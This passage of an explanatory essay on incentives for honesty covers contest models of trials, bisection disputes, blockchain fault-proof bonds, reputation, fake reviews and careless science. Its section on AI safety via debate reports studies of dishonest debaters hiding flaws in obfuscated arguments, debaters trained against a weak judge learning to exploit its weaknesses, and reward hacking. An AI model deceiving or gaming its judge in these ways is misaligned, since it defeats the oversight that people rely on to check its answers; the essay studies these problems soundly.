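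The penalty is larger for messages further from the average, even if they are honest. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's could therefore pay a large penalty for being honest, or decide not to take part, although its data might be especially useful to the others. Dorner and colleagues also don't rule out collusion. If enough firms distort their messages in the same direction, they pull the average towards themselves and each pays a smaller penalty.

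## Disputes in which the honest side can prevail

Bounties and bonds need an arbiter who can tell a true claim from a false one. But if the arbiter has to rely on what the two sides tell her, the dispute becomes another contest, in which both sides spend money on lawyers, witnesses and experts. The honest side can have an advantage, because real documents and honest witnesses tend to support the truth. However, it can often take weeks to disprove a lie that someone invented in minutes.

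### The truth advantage and the cost of refutation

The economist Gordon Tullock modelled a trial as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The truth makes no difference in this basic version. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, made the outcome depend on who was really at fault as well as on effort. A simple way to do this is to count the truthful side's spending τ times. If the truthful side spends h and the lying side spends l, the truthful side wins with probability

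τh / (τh + l).

Friehe and Wohlschlegel (2018) use an equivalent formula in *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems*, but the honest side now has the advantage. As in the café contest, two sides with the same amount at stake spend equally, so the honest side's chance of winning is τ/(τ + 1), or two in three if τ = 2.

Suppose a café owner's rival tells a court that she buys fake reviews. He can make up the story in an afternoon, but she has to trace hundreds of customers to disprove it. If refuting a lie costs k times as much as telling it, each pound she spends has only 1/k of the effect. With equal budgets, her chance of winning is

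τ / (τ + k).

With τ = 2 and k = 3, her probability of winning is 0.4, even though the court gives her evidence twice the weight of his. She would have to spend 1.5 times as much as he does to have an even chance.

| Truthful side's chance with equal budgets | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| τ = 2 | 67% | 40% | 17% |
| τ = 5 | 83% | 63% | 33% |

Someone who can choose which side to argue therefore does better by arguing for the truth only if τ is greater than k. An organiser who wants honesty to be the better strategy can make the arbiter better at recognising the truth, which raises τ, or make lies easier to refute, which lowers k.

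Friehe and Wohlschlegel found that the possibility of an appeal makes the favourite more likely to win, because the favourite has more to gain from winning the first trial. Suppose the truthful side has a two-in-three chance in a single trial. On appeal, its chance with equal spending is 75 per cent if it won the trial and 50 per cent if it lost. If every case goes to appeal, its overall chance rises from 67 to 69 per cent. But when k is greater than τ, the liar is the favourite, so allowing appeals helps him instead.

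A party can exaggerate instead of lying outright. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, treat a trial as a choice between two interpretations of the evidence, each constructed by an interested party. An interpretation further from the most likely one is less likely to win but pays more if it does. For example, a customer who has suffered £100 of damage might have an 80 per cent chance of winning with an honest claim and a 60 per cent chance with a claim for £150. The exaggerated claim would then be worth £90 on average and the honest one £80. A truth advantage may therefore deter wild claims but not moderate exaggeration.

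### Who should look for the evidence

Tullock thought courts could avoid much of this problem by giving the parties less to do. In the adversary system of Britain and the United States, each side hires lawyers to present its case. In the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, the judge does most of the investigating. Zywicki quotes Tullock's illustration in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. If each side provides 45 per cent of the resources in an adversary trial and the government provides the other 10, 55 per cent of the resources go towards finding the truth and 45 per cent towards hiding it. If the government provides 90 per cent and each side only 5, the split is 95 to 5.

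With these figures, and with τ = 2 and k = 3 for everyone looking for the truth, the contest formula gives the truth a 45 per cent chance of winning in the adversary trial and a 93 per cent chance in the inquisitorial one. The difficulty of refuting lies matters much less when the liar controls few of the resources.

Tullock made up the percentages and admitted that he had no real data showing that European courts are more accurate. His calculation also assumes that the judge is competent and impartial. Zywicki agrees that adversary trials cost more, so the economic case for them depends on whether they are more accurate. They might be, because the parties often know where the evidence is and have more reason than a judge to look for it.

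Hearing both sides may also reduce dishonesty. In a model that Fluet helped develop, an arbiter decides how much testimony to hear from parties who can distort the evidence at a cost. Each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when only one does. But the arbiter hears both only if the fixed cost of testifying is low. She hears one if the cost is higher, and neither if it is higher still.

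### When rivals reveal the facts

People often defend adversary trials and a free press by arguing that the truth will come out if rival parties compete to inform the public. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this is right. They assumed that the parties' information is verifiable, so a party can hide a fact but can't successfully invent one.

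Sometimes the truth comes out without competition. Suppose a health inspector gives every café a rating from 1 to 5, and owners can show or hide the certificate but can't forge it. An owner with a 5 will show it. Customers who understand this will conclude that a hidden rating is 4 at best, so an owner with a 4 will show hers too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, so only an owner with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the certificate. Even a café with no competitors therefore reveals its rating, but only if customers know that it has one and understand what the owner wants them to believe.

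If customers don't reason like this, a bad café can keep its rating secret. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally solve the problem when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition this way: the facts are revealed if, whatever they are, at least one party wants them known. For example, a rival café owner who can get a copy of the certificate has good reason to show it to customers.

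The number of rivals matters less than whether their interests conflict. If every café on a street buys meat from the same dirty supplier, none of them wants customers to find out, and adding another café with that supplier wouldn't change this.

The assumption that nobody can forge evidence also matters. When parties can lie easily, the arbiter may hear two conflicting stories and not know which is true. The honest side's chances then depend on τ and k again, unless the arbiter can find a procedure that makes the lie easy to check.

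### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Such a procedure exists for disputes about calculations. Suppose two bookkeepers add up the same million receipts, one at a time, and report different totals. The arbiter could add up all the receipts again, but that would take as long as the original job. Instead, she can ask both bookkeepers for their running totals after 500,000 receipts.

If these totals differ, the disagreement started in the first half. If they are the same, it started in the second half. The arbiter can ignore the other half and ask for the running totals in the middle of the part still in dispute. Each round halves this part, so after about 20 rounds it contains a single receipt (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). The bookkeepers now agree on the total before this receipt and disagree on the total after it. The arbiter adds it to the agreed total and sees who is wrong. Computer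 scientists call this method bisection.

The dishonest bookkeeper and his honest colleague both start from zero but finish with different totals, so their running totals must first differ at some receipt. The dishonest bookkeeper can choose which receipt, but he has to enter a false running total somewhere.

Bisection makes the lie easy to refute. The honest bookkeeper has already worked out all the running totals and only has to report 20 of them, the same number as the liar, so k is about 1. The arbiter can check the decisive step instead of judging who sounds more convincing, so the truth advantage τ is practically unlimited.

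The same method works for a computer program. Instead of running totals, the two sides can exchange short digital fingerprints of the computer's memory at particular steps. Every step must have only one correct result, and the honest side must be able to run the whole program and answer each question in time. The two sides must also agree on the program and the starting data, because bisection can show that somebody added a receipt wrongly but not that somebody forged it.

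### Bonds and floods of false claims

Some blockchains use such disputes to protect large sums of money. The OP Stack, developed for the Optimism network, is software for blockchains that process transactions separately and report the results to Ethereum, a larger blockchain. A false report could let someone withdraw money that isn't theirs, so other participants can challenge it.

In *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System*, Taiwo (2024) explains that a dispute must make both honesty and participation worthwhile. Everyone who makes a claim therefore has to stake a bond. If the claim turns out to be false, its bond goes to a participant who successfully countered it. This pays honest participants for their time and computing costs, but as in the inspection game, they earn nothing from watching when nobody lies.

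A liar may still win by making more false claims than the honest side can afford to answer, since any false claim left unanswered may stand. When the honest side wins, it gets back its own bonds and receives the liar's, but it must first have enough money to stake its own.

The danger is greatest near the end of a dispute, because the last move can require much more computation than the earlier ones. Taiwo gives an example with a depth of 73 moves, enough to narrow down a computation of more than 10²¹ steps if every move halved it. His figures imply a bond of 0.08 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for the first claim and 40 ETH for a claim at the deepest level. If the bond stayed at 0.08 ETH until the last move, an attacker could stake 2 ETH to make 25 false claims at the second-deepest level, and the honest side would have to stake 1,000 ETH to answer them. Measured by these stakes, k would be 500.

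The system prevents this by raising the bond with each move. In the example the increase is about 9 per cent, so an attacker at the second-deepest level must stake almost 37 ETH per claim. Making 25 false claims now takes about 920 ETH, and k falls to about 1.09. The system also calculates bonds from a transaction fee well above the average, which discourages spam and protects honest participants if fees rise during a dispute.

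These defences are expensive for honest participants too. If a dispute reaches the deepest level, each side has to stake more than 200 ETH in total. Taiwo acknowledges that this design uses money inefficiently, and says smaller bonds would let more honest people take part. But different participants can counter different claims, so one person need not provide the whole stake.

### Debate between AI systems

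Most important questions can't be settled by rerunning a calculation. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed extending the idea to questions that AI systems may know more about than the people supervising them. In their proposal, "AI safety via debate," two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI system judges who is right. Developers train the systems to win, which should reward honesty if true answers win more often.

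Suppose one system claims that a long computer program has no security flaws. The judge can't read the whole program, but the other system can point to the section it thinks is unsafe. The first system defends this section by explaining what each part does, and the second disputes one part of the explanation. The argument narrows until the judge can check the remaining disagreement herself.

Irving and his co-authors showed that, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can in theory settle much harder questions than she could by checking one side's argument. In practice, the proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, which in the contest model means that τ must be greater than k.

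#### Flaws that neither side can find

The dishonest side can try to make k enormous. It might break its argument into many parts, only one of which is wrong, so that nobody can find the wrong part with a realistic amount of computing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest side doesn't know where the flaw is either. If there are 1,000 parts and the honest side has to pick one at random, its chance of finding the flaw is 1 in 1,000.

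If the judge rejected every argument that the other side called flawed, a dishonest debater could defeat any long, true argument by insisting that it contained a flaw that was too hard to find. Bisection avoids this problem because the honest bookkeeper has done every step and knows where the two sets of totals differ.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which extends some of this advantage to other questions. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, which grows fairly manageably as questions get larger. The dishonest debater gains nothing from using exponentially more. But the theorem assumes that the honest side can work through a complete argument in a feasible number of steps and that the judge can check individual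 steps. If the steps involve uncertain human judgments, small errors in those judgments must not change the answer much.

Prover-estimator debate is meant for cases in which an AI system knows an answer but can't write out every step, just as an experienced doctor may recognise a disease without being able to explain how. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into parts and claims an answer to each. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each answer is to be right, and doesn't have to find a mistake. The prover then tries to show that one of these estimates is wrong, and the debate continues on that part.

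Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each answer a 99 per cent chance of being right. The prover wants to point to a bad estimate, but the estimate for every correct answer is off by only one percentage point. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by at most a hundredth of a point. Only the estimate for the wrong answer is badly off, and the prover can't find that answer. If the answers are independent, the estimates imply a 63 per cent chance that at least one is wrong, so the judge has good reason to doubt the whole argument.

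According to the theorem, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under assumptions about how stable the argument is. The example suggests why those assumptions are needed. Suppose all 100 answers are correct and the conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest estimator can still put each at 99 per cent. Together these estimates make a true argument look doubtful, but the honest prover can't point to one that is off by more than one percentage point. The honest side therefore needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences, perhaps because several independent lines of evidence support it, but some true claims may not have such an argument.

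These results also require a judge who answers the final, simple questions correctly. Voudouris and others showed that a judge who makes systematic mistakes can let dishonest debaters win, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

#### Early results

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), experimenters typically tell the consultant which answer to defend, and assign it the correct answer in half of cases. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right half the time. Judges also tend to agree more with stronger consultants, which makes the judges less accurate.

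The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2024, with stronger language models as debaters and weaker models or people as judges. Debate raised the share of questions answered correctly from 48 to 76 per cent for the weaker models and from 60 to 88 per cent for people. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further.

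The debaters could give these judges a lot of new information by quoting from the hidden text. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge often had the same information as the debaters. Debate still did better than consultancy, but by less, and it didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier success may therefore have come from the quotations rather than from one side exposing the other's mistakes.

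#### People with mistaken beliefs

Debate is most useful if it can correct a judge who starts with the wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested this with factual claims about Covid-19, on which many people already had strong views. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3 per cent. Language models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate judges after debate than the people they imitated, at 78.5 per cent compared with 70.1 per cent.

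Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft and the risks of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They collected one decision from each of 507 people across several versions of the experiment, and ensured that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. In the main version, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

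The debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not significant. This supports the idea that a judge benefits from hearing the other side, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, so some of its improvement may have been luck. The percentages also imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of this size, the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

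In another version, people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same subject. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

Combining several people's judgments seems more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve people's answers further. An individual's confidence was also informative. Among the 28 per cent of people who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate, three-quarters were right.

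#### AI systems as judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive to settle every debate during training, so developers may want to use weaker AI systems instead. Carro and colleagues had several of them judge the same debates. The table shows results for models that the researchers had not told to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
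| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could help them little and might lead them to change a correct answer. Gemma, a much smaller model, had more room to improve but did no better than chance after the debates. A judge may therefore need a certain level of ability to benefit from a debate.

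The researchers also instructed some models to start with a false belief, which debate often failed to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent afterwards, as if it had considered only the arguments for its initial belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably do better. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered judge often gave in to the other two. Outnumbered judges with a true general belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while those with a false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

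Elasky and colleagues explain more specifically when debate helps an AI judge. In their experiments, one model wrote a computer program or solved a logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The critic could choose its side, whereas Carro and colleagues had told their debaters what to defend. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

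| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in score compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The first pair gained only 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In all three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic could give an input that made the program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. This explanation could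 be wrong, because there were only five pairs and the three that improved were also the most capable.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism may be able to replace a full debate on tasks like these, using fewer resources. The critics mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, which happened 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with consultancy in the three successful pairs.

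#### Whether debaters learn to be honest

Most of these experiments measure whether the judge finds the truth, which is slightly different from whether honesty is the better strategy for a debater. If a debater can choose either side, the opponent takes the other, and the judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time, the debater wins 57.6 per cent of debates by defending the truth and 42.4 per cent by lying. This corresponds to a τ about 1.36 times k. Honesty is better on average, but a debater who learns which lies the judge tends to believe could do better by lying on those questions.

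Training experiments give some evidence of both effects. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and others, who trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. The training made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than a standard method that also used AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score without doing what its developers intended.

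## Reputation, repeated dealing and who stays in the contest

A café owner who buys from the same coffee roaster every month can deal with dishonesty without a court or referee by taking her business elsewhere. The roaster then loses his profit on every later order. If that profit is worth more to him than what he gains by cheating, he has a reason to be honest even without a fine, bonus or bond.

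### When future business outweighs a lie

Suppose the roaster earns m a month from honest orders and could gain an extra g in one month by selling cheap beans as expensive ones. The café owner finds out with probability q and never buys from him again. He gives next month's earnings a weight of β compared with this month's, the following month's a weight of β², and so on. β is less than 1 because he prefers to have money sooner and because the café might close anyway. His later honest earnings are therefore worth

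m(β + β² + β³ + …) = βm / (1 − β)

and he loses them with probability q if he cheats. Honesty pays when

g ≤ qβm / (1 − β).

If g is 3, m is 1 and q is 0.5, β must be at least 0.86 for him to stay honest. At β = 0.9, he loses 4.5 on average by cheating, which is more than the 3 he gains, so he stays honest. At β = 0.8, he loses only 2, so he cheats. The condition is the same if he plans to cheat every month until she catches him.

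Competition can weaken this incentive by reducing m. At β = 0.9, honesty pays only if the roaster earns at least 0.67 a month from honest orders. If rivals force his prices down until he earns only 0.6, he is better off cheating.

Anonymity reduces q. A tourist who never returns can't punish a bad café by staying away, so the owner loses future business only if the tourist warns others who can identify the café. At β = 0.9, the chance of this must be at least one in three for honesty to be the better choice.

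A cheat may also start again under a new name. Suppose new roasters earn nothing until they gain customers' trust, and then earn 1 a month. At β = 0.9, the period without earnings must last at least 11 months to keep an established roaster honest. An entry fee of 6.7 would also be enough, but both measures burden honest newcomers too. A stake that sellers forfeit if they cheat avoids some of this problem, as in the marketplace experiment where sellers could change their brand name but not recover a lost warrant.

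The incentive to be honest disappears near the end of a relationship. If the roaster will retire on a fixed date and his customers suspect nothing, at β = 0.9 he does best to be honest until the last four months and then cheat in each of them. If customers know the date, they should refuse to buy in the final month, because he will certainly cheat. But then he has nothing to lose in the month before, so they should refuse to buy then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so they should never trust him. He can avoid this problem if he can sell the business with its good name, since he then has something to lose until the day he leaves.

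A seller can also build a reputation on small deals and use it for a large one, where g is much bigger. Brown and Morgan described an eBay seller who sold jokes for a penny each to collect good ratings, then began selling undeveloped land. A good record shows only that someone was honest when the stakes were lower. In the *Honest Lies* experiment, 95 per cent of participants gave up some money to look honest, but only 44 per cent showed a preference for being honest. Once they had made themselves look honest, people cheated as much as they could.

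### Honest sellers who leave the market

Reputation takes time to build, and honest sellers may not survive long enough to benefit from it. George Akerlof explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after an American term for bad used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. If that is too little for the owners of good cars, they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

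Suppose a bag of good coffee costs an honest roaster £10 to produce and is worth £14 to a café. A dishonest roaster's bag looks the same, but costs £4 and is worth £5. If 70 per cent of roasters are honest, cafés will pay up to £11.30 for a bag. At that price, an honest roaster makes £1.30 a bag and a dishonest one £7.30. If only half are honest, cafés will pay at most £9.50, so the honest roasters lose money and leave. The price then falls to £5. Cafés and honest roasters would both gain from trading good coffee at £12, but they don't because cafés can't tell which coffee is good.

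The honest roasters leave whenever their share falls below 56 per cent. Dishonesty therefore does more damage than the cafés' losses from bad coffee because, as Akerlof pointed out, it also destroys honest businesses.

In one of Akerlof's examples, car quality varies continuously and each car is worth 50 per cent more to buyers than to its owner, yet no cars are sold. At any given price, owners offer their cars only if they value them at less than that price. The average car on offer is therefore worth half the price to its owner and three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so buyers refuse every price.

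Akerlof suggested that guarantees, brand names and licences help prevent this. Each helps buyers recognise good sellers, but a new seller may not have any of them.

### Paying for reviews

Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020), in *Buying reputation as a signal of quality*, studied rebates for feedback, which new sellers can use. The Chinese marketplace Taobao began letting sellers offer buyers these small rebates in March 2012. Software decided whether a review was detailed enough to earn the rebate, whether or not it was favourable.

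This offer was more attractive to good sellers than to bad ones. When a buyer left no feedback, Taobao automatically recorded a positive rating, so a bad seller who offered a rebate was paying buyers to replace some of these automatic ratings with complaints.

Li and colleagues found that the rebates raised sales by 36 per cent, and that sellers used them mainly for good products, especially those without established feedback. In their 2016 working paper, which analysed about 7 million transactions by 12,857 sellers, they estimated the increase at about 29 per cent, equivalent to the effect of a price cut of about 9 per cent. The increase was about 40 per cent for mobile phones and jeans but only 7 per cent for memory cards. Li and colleagues suggest that a sign of quality matters more when a product is expensive, like a phone, or hard to judge before buying, like jeans.

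The rebate itself was probably too small to attract many buyers, since the average cash payment was only 1.4 yuan. The number of ratings without any text also rose by 14 per cent, although buyers who left them could not claim the money. This suggests that buyers took the offer as a sign of quality. However, Li and colleagues could not fully rule out that sellers had improved their products' pictures or descriptions in the same month.

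The signal may also stop working if bad sellers copy it. Li (2010) had earlier proposed such rebates and showed that good and bad sellers can both offer them in equilibrium. Buyers then learn nothing from the offer, but they can still learn which sellers are good from the reviews it produces.

Paying for reviews can make them too generous. According to the Taobao working paper, when Cabral and Li (2012) offered eBay buyers money for any feedback, the buyers left more feedback, and it was more favourable, but they did not pay higher prices. On Taobao, however, the same product did not receive a higher share of positive ratings when its seller offered a rebate.

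Some Taobao sellers put notes in their parcels offering money only for positive reviews, and some websites sold such reviews. These payments don't separate good sellers from bad ones, because a bad seller gains at least as much from false praise. A study by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that ratings and sales rose briefly for Amazon products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers in private Facebook groups. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests most products were poor.

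Fake reviews can also harm a rival directly. In 2014, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers could. Hotels near competitors with a strong incentive to cheat had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor. Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive, but the Amazon sellers got round that requirement by refunding their reviewers.

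Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) found in *Learning from Online Ratings* that buyers learn quickly about sellers even when ratings are biased. A café owner's fake reviews may therefore help her only until enough real customers have reviewed their meals. If each customer visits only once, though, the advantage could still last long enough to put an honest rival out of business.

### Who chooses to compete

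People often choose whether to enter a contest, and honest people may stay out if they expect to lose to cheats. Honest coffee roasters, for example, stay out of the market when the price of coffee is too low.

In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty* (2014), Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan gave 119 participants at the University of Queensland five minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Only ten of the grids had a solution. Participants reported how many grids they had solved, and the researchers counted the correct answers later. Under a fixed rate, participants earned one Australian dollar for each grid they reported. In a contest, whoever reported more than a randomly chosen opponent earned two dollars a grid, and the loser earned nothing. Participants tried both schemes and then chose one for a final round.

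Competition moderately increased lying in this study, although Dutcher and colleagues cited it as finding very little effect. The share of people who over-reported rose from 45 per cent under the fixed rate to 63 per cent in the contest, and the average exaggeration rose from 3.3 to 4.2 grids. In the first round alone, before experience of one scheme could affect behaviour in the other, nearly twice as many people lied in the contest. People who began with the contest also lied more when they later moved to the fixed rate, so dishonesty may persist after the competition ends.

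Competition also led people to solve fewer grids, perhaps because an invented answer paid as much as a real one and honest people did not expect to win.

When people could choose, 40 per cent of those who had lied under both schemes entered the contest, compared with 24 per cent of those who had never lied. Men and people who liked risk were also more likely to enter, but dishonesty was still linked to entry after the researchers allowed for this. Those who had lied only in the contest chose much as honest people did. They seem to have lied because they felt they had to, and avoided the contest once they could. Nobody who gave other people's dishonesty as a reason for their choice entered the contest.

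The few participants who never lied and still chose the contest worked hard, solving an average of 5.0 grids, compared with 2.4 when the researchers had made them compete. As a result, total output was about the same under both schemes in the final round. This encouraging result depends on very few people, since only 41 participants, honest or not, chose the contest.

The evidence that dishonest people prefer contests is also mixed. In Dutcher and colleagues' experiment, a person's earlier dishonesty did not predict whether they chose to compete. This may be because the loser still earned €0.10 a problem, so an honest person risked less by entering.

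### Honesty and the choice of a public career

Two studies of students suggest that government jobs can attract honest people in one country and dishonest people in another. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated on a simple task were more likely to want these jobs. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite in Denmark.

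The Indian students did the same kind of private die-roll task that Abeler and colleagues reviewed, but with 42 rolls each. In a 2014 version of the study, 34 per cent of the 669 students claimed totals that honest reporting would produce at most about 1 per cent of the time. Students who appeared to cheat were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job.

Hanna and Wang also gave the die-rolling task to 165 government nurses, whose attendance Hanna and another researcher had checked with surprise visits. Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent. The task therefore seems to predict dishonesty at work, though the nurses played for sweets instead of money. Selecting the most able applicants would not have changed the average level of dishonesty, because ability and cheating were unrelated.

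In Denmark, students of law, economics and political science guessed the result of a die roll and reported their guess after seeing the result. According to the 2018 version of the study, those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others. Dishonest students cared more about pay and gave less to others, and these differences accounted for about 30 per cent of the link between honesty and career choice.

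Danish public servants earn less than they could in the private sector. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. But low pay doesn't always keep a public service honest. Suppose a private job pays 100. An honest person values the chance to serve the public at 15, while a dishonest person doesn't value it but would take any bribes available.

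| Bribes available in the public job | Public pay needed to attract an honest person | Public pay needed to attract a dishonest person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 100 |
| 10 | 85 | 90 |
| 20 | 85 | 80 |

Without bribes, any public salary between 85 and 100 attracts only the honest person. If bribes are worth 20, no salary does, and a pay cut drives out the honest person first. The government has to reduce the opportunities for corruption before it can use pay to attract only honest people.

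This would explain why the two countries differ and why the difference might last, since a corrupt service attracts people who keep it corrupt and an honest one puts them off. But the studies don't prove it, because they recorded where students planned to work, not where they eventually worked, and India and Denmark differ in many other ways. Barfort and colleagues also mention a small Indonesian study that found no link between bribery in an experiment and a preference for public sector work. Higher pay might still reduce corruption among people already in the job, by giving them more to lose if they are caught.

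### How careless methods spread

Contests can also favour bad practice when nobody means to cheat. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed this with a computer model of 100 laboratories. All the scientists are honest, but some take more care than others. Careful methods take longer, and a laboratory with effort e (between 1 and 100) starts a new study in each period with probability

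1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

One new hypothesis in ten is true. In the main version of the model, a laboratory confirms a true hypothesis with probability W = 0.8, known as its power. It wrongly confirms a false one with probability

W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Journals publish only positive results for new hypotheses. The table applies these formulas to three laboratories that make no attempt to repeat earlier work.

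| Effort | Studies per 100 periods | False hypotheses wrongly confirmed | Papers per 100 periods | Papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers as the most careful one. It runs more studies, but most of the extra papers report false findings.

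At the end of each period, the model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most publishing success founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. This represents students who learn from successful scientists and later run laboratories of their own. Over a million periods, effort fell and false findings became more common, although no scientist had decided to be less careful.

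Replication did not solve the problem in Smaldino and McElreath's model, although a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, laboratories' effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

A simpler version of the model shows why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average than careless ones, but the highest scores went to careless laboratories that were lucky enough to avoid a failed replication. Since the top scorers started most of the new laboratories, their methods spread. An expected penalty that would deter a calculating cheat can therefore fail in a contest where only the very best results count.

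Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction reporting a coding error in the simulation meant to let replication rates evolve. They said their conclusions still held after they fixed it. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an attempt to rebuild the model without the original authors' help.

The evidence from real science fits the model but doesn't prove it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite decades of advice. Scientists may instead be choosing weak methods because doing so benefits them. In a separate model by Higginson and Munafò, researchers did best for themselves by running small studies of new ideas, with 10 to 40 per cent power, according to *Simple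 changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole*. Both processes could operate at once. Many employers also judge scientists on more than their number of papers, which would weaken the selection for careless work.

One reform is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. If journals published every study in the model and all papers counted equally, the laboratory with an effort of 15 would publish only 22 per cent more than the careful one, instead of about 155 per cent more. The remaining advantage would come from working faster, so reviewers would also need to reject careless plans. Allen and Mehler found that registered reports contain far more negative results than other papers, which suggests that they reduce the bias towards positive findings.

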